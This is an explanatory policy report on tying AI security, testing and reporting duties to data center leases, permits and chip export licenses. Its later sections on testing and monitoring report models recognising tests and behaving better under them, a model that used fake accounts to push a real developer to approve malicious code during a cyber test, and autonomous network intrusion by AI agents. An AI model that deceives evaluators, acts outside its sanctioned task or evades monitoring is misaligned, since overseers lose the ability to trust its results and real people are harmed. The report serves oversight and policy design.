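# Attaching conditions on AI training to data center permits and chip export licenses

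## How approvals for data centers and chips reach the companies that train AI

An infrastructure condition is a duty that a company must accept to receive a lease, a permit or an export license for the land, buildings or chips that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Governments already decide who may build on public land, what may be built on a given plot and which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips. Under some proposals, a company would get its site or chips only if whoever uses them to train models follows rules on security, testing and reporting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could make access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a scheme that regulates the most capable ("frontier") models. Companies would have a reason to join because those chips are in short supply.

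Often one company applies for the approval and another trains the model. An AI developer may rent computing time from a second company, whose chips are in a third company's building on government-owned land. A term in the land lease binds the building's owner, but it binds the developer only if every contract in between includes it.

### Training, compute and the case for regulating through chips

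Developers train an AI model with software that feeds it huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its output. They then run the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Inference requires only the weights, suitable chips and fairly ordinary software, so a thief who copies the weights has, for most purposes, taken the model.

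Both stages use compute, the field's word for processing power. The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A training run's total compute is the number of these operations it performs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny, and predicts that governments will raise it over time so that it covers only a few systems. The paper acknowledges that a rule tied to dangerous capabilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after release, whereas they have to secure the compute before training.

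Chips also have properties that make them easier to regulate. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the usual case, which is that compute is detectable (a large data center is hard to hide), excludable (a seller can refuse to deliver) and quantifiable (officials can count chips). Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated, with a handful of firms controlling the design, the fabrication and the critical equipment. Little of this holds for an algorithm, which a researcher can quickly post online.

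This leverage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the narrow supply chain as an advantage that governments could lose, since new chips are easy to track only while they come from few sources. It urges governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to comply with a future verification regime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the types of compute developers can use for AI may also change.

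### From the chip designer to the final user

A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD sends its design to a foundry, which fabricates the chip, and a packaging firm finishes it. A server maker builds the chips into machines, and a buyer installs the machines in a data center. One company may own the building while another, the operator, runs it. A cloud provider may own the chips and lease only the floor space. The provider rents out computing time, sometimes to a reseller who rents it out again. The tenant, a company that uses a data center it does not run, comes near the end of the chain, followed by the people who use the finished model.

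*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many developers rent computing power. Frontier training takes place in data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips. These data centers cost a lot up front but less per unit at scale, which favors the hyperscalers, the very large computing companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

| Position in the chain | What the company does | Where a government approval enters |
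|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, foundry, server maker | Makes the hardware and ships it | Export license, if the chip, destination, buyer or use calls for one |
| Data center owner | Holds the site and the building | Land lease from a public landowner; zoning and building permits |
| Operator | Runs power, cooling and physical access | Usually through its contract with the owner |
| Cloud provider | Controls the chips and rents out time on them | Export license, as the recipient of the chips |
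| Reseller | Buys computing time and sells it on | Only through its contract with the provider |
| Tenant | Trains or runs models | Only through its contract with the provider, reseller or owner |
| Final user | Uses the finished model | Only through the tenant's terms of service |

Direct approvals become less common toward the bottom of the table, where the training happens. Lawyers address this with a flow-down clause, a contract term that requires a buyer or tenant to impose the same duties on its own customers. If a license requires a cloud provider to screen everyone who uses its chips, the provider has to write that duty into its contract with a reseller, and the reseller has to write it into its contract with the tenant.

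Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies, as airlines do when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding. Providers would help secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Some companies have more than one role. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centers and trains models, so a condition on its data centers applies directly to the developer. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply in such cases, because an AI company could otherwise escape them by calling its usage internal.

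The approvals also cover different territory. A lease or zoning permit governs one site, so a county board in Virginia has no authority over a data center in Abu Dhabi. An export license covers chips sent abroad, but a US developer that trains in a US data center doesn't need one for the hardware there. To apply the same testing requirement at home and abroad, a government would have to write it into both kinds of approval or pass a law that regulates developers directly.

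### How US export law measures chips and sorts countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues export licenses for advanced chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for civilian goods that also have military uses. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this rule still applies to advanced computing items for destinations worldwide. A chip made by a Taiwanese foundry can therefore need a US license to be shipped to Malaysia.

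Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of AI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers letters, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory papers, and that it defines SI by the existing statutory definition of AI. The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) are therefore AI chips. The phrase does not imply a machine that surpasses human ability, which is what AI companies usually mean by superintelligence. Some agencies still use both the old and new terms, occasionally on the same web page.

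To decide which chips need a license, BIS relies mainly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI chips spend much of their time doing this. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so the formula multiplies by bit length to make speeds at different lengths comparable.

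A chip that can perform 150 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. Its data sheet would list 300 teraFLOPS, or 300 trillion operations per second, because each step counts as two operations. A chip that performs 300 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP, since 2 × 300 × 8 is also 4,800. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The score is based on the maker's claimed theoretical maximum, so it doesn't measure how much the owner uses the chip. The 2023 rule's top category covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with chips that had a TPP of at least 1,600 and high enough performance per unit of silicon area.

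TPP measures speed, weighted by bit length, so it can't be compared directly with the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, which is the total computation in a training run. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access applies when a data center gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which equals 2,500 of the chips in the example. At 16 bits, that is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Chips running continuously at that speed would need a little over four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic would halve the time, but real chips run below their peak speed, which would lengthen it. A customer below the limit would therefore struggle to complete a training run of that size in a useful amount of time, though it could still run finished models.

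The EAR also sort countries into groups labeled with a letter and a number. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside this group. The 2023 rule required a license for top-category chips going to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6, the groups of close US partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to buyers the controls are meant to exclude.

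A license requirement can depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are shipped. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery through a subsidiary elsewhere. A reexport, which takes a controlled item from one foreign country to another, can need its own license, even years after the chips left the factory. So can an in-country transfer, which hands the item to a new user or a new use within the same country.

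### License requirements and license conditions

A license requirement means that a company must get approval from BIS before it ships. A condition is a term that BIS attaches to that approval. Without conditions, a government can refuse a shipment but can't use the license to shape what happens after delivery.

BIS's review policy tells applicants how it will weigh a license request. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to, and under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless it finds a reason to approve. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most destinations and a presumption of denial for Macau and Country Group D:5. In January 2026 it moved some chips for China and Macau to a third policy, case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth,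 such as Nvidia's H200, and applies only if the exporter meets a list of conditions. One condition is that the recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from accessing the chips remotely. Another caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of the same product that goes to customers in the United States. Exporters still need a license to ship these chips to China, but they now have a better chance of approval if they meet the conditions.

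The public can read conditions like these because BIS published them in a rule, but the terms of individual licenses are harder to find. When a commenter on the first chip controls asked for statistics that included licenses with restrictive conditions, BIS replied that the law requires it to withhold such information unless disclosure serves the national interest, with an exception for certain requests by congressional committees. Researchers outside government therefore rely mostly on published rules and what companies choose to reveal.

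### Access, security and training conditions

A government might attach three kinds of conditions to a site or a shipment. An access condition governs who may use the chips. A security condition governs how the operator, provider and tenant guard the chips and the model weights on them. A training condition governs how the tenant trains and tests its model and what it reports about the results.

Proposals often bundle different kinds of conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* groups the duties of AI companies into notifying the government before a frontier training run, providing information about physical security and cybersecurity, reporting large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing the results of safety tests. Notice and test results are training conditions, information about security is a security condition, and reports on foreign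 cloud jobs mainly show who is using the chips. A license could include any one of these without the others.

Conditions on access, security and training should be kept apart because each requires something different of the companies in the chain. A cloud provider has to know whom it bills, which helps it meet a condition on access. It also controls at least part of the security of its own data centers and networks. It is in a much weaker position to meet a condition on training. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably tell what type of workload a customer is running and how much compute it has used, but cannot verify the training data, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

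The published US chip rules deal mainly with access. The January 2026 conditions require the recipient to screen its users, and the November 2026 rule depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters. The November rule also depends partly on how the chips are used, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. But it sets no requirements for how to train or test a model.

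Security requirements are less settled in export law. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export classification for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the classification along with most of the rule's other provisions. Without the classification, the protection of weights stored abroad depends more heavily on the security terms that the chip license, or contracts under it, impose on the data center's operator.

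## What tenants would be required to do: security, evaluation and monitoring

An enforceable condition has to state which models it covers, what the tenant must do and by when, and what evidence will show that the tenant did it. If the tenant only promised to take reasonable security measures, an inspector could check almost nothing. A duty to protect model weights also has to name each company responsible and its share of the work, because the operator controls the building, the cloud provider usually controls the network, and the tenant controls its own software and the staff who handle the model.

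### Security levels for model weights

Most writing on this subject borrows a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), a US research organization, examined what it would take to stop different kinds of thieves. RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of building a model. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and estimated that the compute for running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Weights are also easier to guard than the model's design, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and few of the people who use them need to read the whole file.

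For its report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, then estimated which attack methods each category could use. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of the five security levels (SL) corresponds to one category of attacker.

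| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and put moderate effort into any one of them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and company insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations, when the theft is a top priority |

*Security*, a talk from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, describes SL5 as the level for a company that a state has made a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI data centers, claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" an operation against such a target by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

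An inspector can't check a definition like that directly, because it describes the attacker and not the building. RAND therefore also proposed preliminary benchmarks, which list protective measures for each level. At SL3, for example, staff and software would work with the weights through interfaces that resist copying. A license or lease would have to cite measures of this kind. Hypothetical wording might run:

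> The tenant shall keep the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only on systems that meet the SL3 measures in Annex A. Before training begins, and every twelve months afterward, an assessor approved by the agency shall inspect those systems and try to extract a decoy file as large as the weights. The operator and the cloud provider shall give the assessor access to the building, the network and the records of outgoing data. The tenant shall report any suspected theft within 72 hours.

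The main evidence of the tenant's security would be the assessor's report, along with a list of every account that can read the full weights and the records of data leaving the site. Stealing the weights would mean moving terabytes out of the building, which takes time and shows up in traffic records if somebody is watching. Commercial use makes the weights harder to protect, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours and the operator can't simply disconnect the machines that hold it.

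The clause's main weakness is that meeting Annex A does not prove a tenant could stop a real attacker. An assessor can confirm that a measure is in place and that one team failed to steal a decoy, but not that a state agency with unpublished methods would also fail. Some security specialists doubt that any company could hold out against such an agency for long. The condition can reasonably aim only to make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but the agency imposing it should then describe it that way and not treat an SL5 certificate as a guarantee.

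A clause about weights also does not cover what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. These are spread across source code, messages, experiments and people's memories, and an employee can pass on some of them in a short conversation. The report identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate set of five security levels. A rival that obtained the techniques would still have to pay for its own training run, so guarding the weights keeps much of its value.

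### Faster permits in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case for tying security requirements to federal support for infrastructure. It proposes "Special Compute Zones," areas where the federal government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, the companies that build, operate and use the data centers would have to protect their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers, a standard RAND calls SL5. The government would help by testing the defenses, clearing personnel and securing critical supplies.

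IFP justifies the trade by pointing to a market failure. If a foreign state steals a powerful model, much of the harm falls on the public, but the developer bears the whole cost of preventing the theft. Developers are also racing one another, so a company that stops to build defenses against state hackers may fall behind one that doesn't. IFP wants the government to compensate companies for this delay by getting them electricity sooner, which they value more than the time they lose.

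IFP's cost figures show that waiting for power costs a developer far more than the power itself. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per chip for Nvidia's H100 generation. Spread over four years, that is $11,250 a year, and electricity costs about 5% as much. A company that has bought its chips and is waiting for power therefore wastes more than $900 of capital per chip every month, while the electricity to run each chip would cost under $50. New transmission lines take ten years on average. A developer facing such a delay might accept a demanding security clause to get power sooner, but a discount on electricity would hardly interest it.

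IFP also notes that federal money often comes with security terms. Grid resilience grants require recipients to align with cybersecurity standards, and the Commerce Department can take back CHIPS and Science Act semiconductor subsidies from companies that break their commitments. The validated end user program, under which BIS approves foreign chip buyers in advance, also imposes security duties. IFP judged the security terms in President Biden's Executive Order 14141, on AI data centers on federal land, too weak for the threat.

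An agency can reclaim a CHIPS subsidy, but it can't easily take back faster permitting once the power plant is running. The government would keep more leverage if it paid out financing in stages or required the tenant to renew its right to use the site. The conditions would also apply only to companies that want a place in a zone. A developer with enough power elsewhere could avoid the security duties by declining the offer, and the race that IFP describes would continue between companies inside and outside the zones. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes a European version that would go further, because an EU regulation would require member states to create zones and would harmonize the security rules in them.

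Residents near the site may object to what tenants would get in return. AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* argues that such zones lack ways for communities to hold companies to account and rarely benefit the people who live there. The paper is about state tax breaks, which differ from IFP's federal scheme. But IFP would also cut back environmental review, so neighbors would lose some say over a project for the sake of a national benefit.

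### How AI intruders change the level required

RAND based its categories on the assumption that skilled attacks need skilled people. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on December 1, 2026, provides evidence that this is changing. It describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, which was the hardest AISI had built. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had reported the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network as recently as April.

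The attacks were cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network followed many recommended defensive practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design.

The test conditions did favor the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public version. The missing safeguards matter less for a security condition than for ordinary users, because a thief with a stolen copy of such a model could also run it without them. Zero Energy also imitates a company's general network, which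 is an easier target than a data center built to hold model weights should be.

The results weaken the link between an attacker's budget and its skill, though they don't translate into a RAND level. If $168 buys a break-in that used to take an experienced team, a small criminal group can attempt what RAND's experts in 2024 expected only from a larger one. A second IFP essay, which shares authors with the RAND report, warns of this and calls for a national effort to reach SL5. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved none of the challenges rated elite and 39% of those rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

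For frontier weights, SL3 looks like a minimum, and the measures that achieved it in 2024 may no longer do so. If a twenty-year lease fixed Annex A at signing, the tenant would soon be protecting against attackers less capable than the ones it faced. The agency therefore needs the right to revise the annex, and the assessor should attack the system with the strongest models available at the time of each assessment.

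### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Customers can still do serious harm with a secure model. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause such harm, for instance by making a weapon or breaking into computers. Testers give the model relevant tasks and compare the results with a threshold set beforehand. They often switch off the model's safeguards to learn what it can do if someone gets around them.

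Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer uses such thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the first threshold but not the second. It released the general-access version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model, so the result determined the precautions but did not alone determine whether the model was released.

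A developer knows its model best and has the most to lose from a bad result. Private evaluators are more independent, but they depend on the developer for access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement, using access to the model and some information that Anthropic supplied. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Although METR discloses all this, a regulator relying on the summary as proof of compliance would still want to see the original draft.

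Government institutes answer to the public, but they have had no guaranteed access to the models. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that both companies might keep new models from AISI. The institute has since tested pre-release models from both. AISI is also not seeking to mandate requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). An American condition would more naturally name AISI's US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

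A government can make sharing a model for testing a term of a developer's data center contract, which the developer can't refuse as easily as a voluntary request. The government would then have a duty to provide a tester on time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most of its work about two months later. If a tenant may not release a model until one particular institute has tested it, a similar pause would delay the release through no fault of the tenant's.

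The agency also has to choose between requiring a test and requiring a passing result. In a capability test, a model passes by failing at the task, so a lazy tester produces the most reassuring result. If the tenant's right to use its site depended on passing, the tenant would have every reason to pick easy tests and stop early. Requiring the test and its full results creates less of that pressure, though it leaves the agency with no power over an alarming answer. A clause could combine the two by linking thresholds to safeguards:

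> At least 30 days before it releases a model trained at this site, or uses it for the company's own research, the tenant shall give an evaluator approved by the agency access to the model with safeguards on and off. The evaluator shall send its complete report to the agency before the tenant sees it. If the model crosses a threshold in Annex B, the tenant shall not proceed until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards listed for that threshold are working.

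Internal research is mentioned because AISI has warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. To show compliance, the tenant would need the evaluator's report, a record of the versions it supplied and, where a threshold applies, test results for the safeguards.

### When a model suspects a test

A test predicts a model's behavior only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems open to oversight are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

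A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested and then carry on as before, so the 96% figure alone doesn't show that the test results were wrong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audits, which used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, those readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

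In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but regulators should worry about models that behave better when told they are being tested.

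The damage this does depends on what the test measures. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test, so the Zero Energy results are still valid. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model may have held back. Tests of conduct, such as whether a model cheats or exceeds its instructions, are affected most, because a model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Even specialists can't always tell when this has happened. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in a replayed scenario because of improved training or because they recognized a test.

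The main objection to requiring a passing result for a permit or license is that developers would keep adjusting models until they passed, and a model that had only become better at spotting tests would pass too. This objection applies less to a requirement to test and disclose the results, particularly if the evaluator must run each conduct test with and without cues that it is a test and report the difference.

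### Reports, incidents and logs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release remain necessary but should no longer be the main safeguard. It puts more emphasis on staged release, live data from running systems, incident handling and repeated authorization. Infrastructure is well suited to repeated authorization because a developer needs power and chips every day, so the agency can review its permission periodically, whereas a test before release happens once.

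The simplest monitoring duty is to give notice of a large training run. The usual threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also called for reports on any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days at peak speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of peak. Regulators could therefore use the cluster reports to identify sites able to finish a reportable run quickly, even before a run had started.

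Hypothetical wording for the monitoring duties might be:

> The tenant shall notify the agency 30 days before any training run that it expects to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute from every site and provider, and report the actual total when the run ends. If the tenant learns that its model acted on outside people or systems without authorization, the tenant shall report the incident within 72 hours and deliver a full analysis within 90 days. For two years, the tenant shall keep records of compute use and its agents' actions and let the agency's examiner search them.

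The agency could use the cloud provider's billing records to check the reported total for one site, though technical checks on what the tenant did with the compute are harder. A total covering "every site and provider" is also harder to verify, because a tenant that splits a run between two companies may stay below the threshold at each, and neither company can see the other's share. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so over time more capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover those models, but also a growing number of ordinary projects.

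The testing accident behind AISI's pause illustrates what an incident-reporting clause needs. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI published a first report on August 4, 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23. The eleven-week gap suggests that a clause needs a short deadline for the facts and a longer one for the explanation. The evaluator also needs its own reporting duty, because AISI was running the test and Anthropic could not have reported the incident until AISI told it what had happened.

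With stored logs, a developer can search for incidents that nobody noticed. After four accidents in which a setup error had connected models to the open internet during tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for more. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic was searching its own records with its own model, which is why the clause lets an outside examiner search the logs too.

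AISI's findings on monitoring point to a limit on what an examiner can learn from such records. Overseers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. If models write down less of what drives their actions, an examiner will learn less from the logs, even though the logs will still be complete.

Developers will probably object to these duties mainly on grounds of confidentiality. Logs can contain customers' data, and records of training runs contain techniques that RAND's 2026 report recommends companies protect. An archive open to government examiners would give thieves another place to steal those techniques. The agency could reduce the risk by examining the records at the tenant's site, taking away only its findings, and requiring the tenant to protect the archive with the same security measures as the model weights.

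## Conditions in federal land leases and local building permits

In January 2025 the federal government planned to put such duties into leases of its own land. The White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which President Biden signed six days before leaving office, told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The target was to start construction by January 1, 2026, and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the Energy Department had opened bidding on any site. Several of the order's terms would not have covered the company that trained the model.

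### The lease terms in Executive Order 14141

The order defined a frontier AI data center as one that a company could use to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. Because this definition has no FLOP threshold, it does not need revision as models improve. But a company has to guess what the state of the art will be when its data center opens, whereas it could calculate whether a training run would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

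The departments would have had some influence before signing a lease. Bidders had to describe the training they expected to do at the site and the security measures they proposed, and the departments would weigh those plans alongside financing, energy use and labor standards. The winners would then negotiate leases that included five terms on models, chips or the people involved with them.

| Lease term | Companies it bound | Who would check or decide |
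|---|---|---|
| Follow security standards for equipment, data and model weights at the site | No company named; in practice, whoever signed the lease | Commerce Department bodies would choose the standards; no inspector named |
| Sign an agreement to facilitate research and evaluations on models at the site | Owners or operators of frontier data centers | US AI Safety Institute |
| Report investors, and limit the role of any the government considers a security risk | Companies under contract with either department | Secretary of Defense or Energy |
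| Join recurring security assessments and offer models to the government for national security work | Owners or operators of AI data centers on the site | Federal agencies, as assessors and customers |
| Buy a share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips | AI developers that both owned and operated a frontier data center | Secretary of Defense or Energy, consulting Commerce |

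The security term applied to weights that a company developed or only stored at the site. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, would choose suitable existing standards and write further guidelines for frontier training. The order did not specify which attackers the defenses had to stop. A separate provision gave the Defense Secretary a year to write rules, with penalties, to protect computing hardware on Defense Department sites, and required a review of them at least annually. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules where the law allowed. These reviews could have let the government raise its requirements as attackers improved, at least for hardware.

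The evaluation term was weaker. It required companies to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, and such memoranda usually record intentions and create few enforceable duties. Refusing to sign would have broken the lease, but signing and then cooperating slowly might not have, because the order set no deadline for tests, defined no passing result and did not require companies to delay a model's release.

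A bigger gap was that the company required to sign the memorandum might not be the AI developer. If a property company leased the land, built the data center and rented it to a developer, the property company would sign but have no model to submit. It would also have to promise the government access to models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates, though the models belonged to its tenant. The order explicitly allowed one company to own the infrastructure while others operated it or worked there. To reach the developer, the departments would have needed flow-down clauses in the property company's contracts, which would pass the obligations on to its tenant, but the order did not expressly call for them. The chip term had a similar gap, because a developer that rented its data center owed nothing under it.

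The investor term covered funding for the building and for the development, operation or use of models running inside it. A property company would therefore have had to ask its tenants who funded them, which it could do fairly easily before the tenants moved in.

The two Secretaries had to require each of these terms only as far as their legal powers allowed and as they thought consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A Secretary who disliked the evaluation term could probably have left it out without violating the order.

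### Revocation and the solicitations that followed

The White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), signed on July 23, revoked the Biden order. The administration objected to "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The Biden order did require new clean power for each data center, but the revocation also ended its requirements on model weights and evaluations, which the new order did not replace.

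Executive Order 14318 offers large projects support such as loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental review. Eligible projects include any data center that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or has at least $500 million in committed investment. The order also directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites, and the Defense Department to competitively lease suitable land on military bases. Defense leases are subject to "security and force protection considerations," which concern the safety of the base and its personnel more than the theft of a tenant's model.

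If the departments had signed leases under the Biden order, the order's terms would have been harder to undo. A president can revoke an order alone, but a lease is a contract, and changing it generally requires both parties' consent. A later administration could still have declined to enforce the security duties, but they would have stayed in the lease, and the next administration could have enforced them.

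The Energy Department began soliciting proposals soon after the revocation. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* lists four solicitations in September and October 2025, for Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. At each site the winner will build, operate and eventually dismantle the project on land it takes "as is."

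The Department of Energy's solicitations for AI infrastructure at Oak Ridge and Paducah screen mainly for foreign ownership. The Oak Ridge solicitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), prohibits certain "entities of concern" and requires bidders to disclose foreign connections. Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, a contracting database's summary of the Oak Ridge files, adds that bidders must be organized in the United States and have majority domestic ownership. For Paducah, Sweetspot's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* describes a mandatory check for foreign influence, separate from the technical review. A company needs the department's written consent to transfer its rights later to a foreign-influenced buyer.

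The department told bidders at Oak Ridge that there are no restrictions on future tenants except foreign entities, according to Sweetspot's summary. If the final lease follows that answer, an American developer could rent the whole data center and train a frontier model there without promising the department to test it. The lease would run for 20 to 30 years, with options to renew. The draft reserves the government's right to enter the premises and requires the company to follow security regulations. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that proposals must also include cybersecurity compliance. These terms protect the site and may incidentally protect the model's weights, but they fall well short of a duty to secure a model against state hackers.

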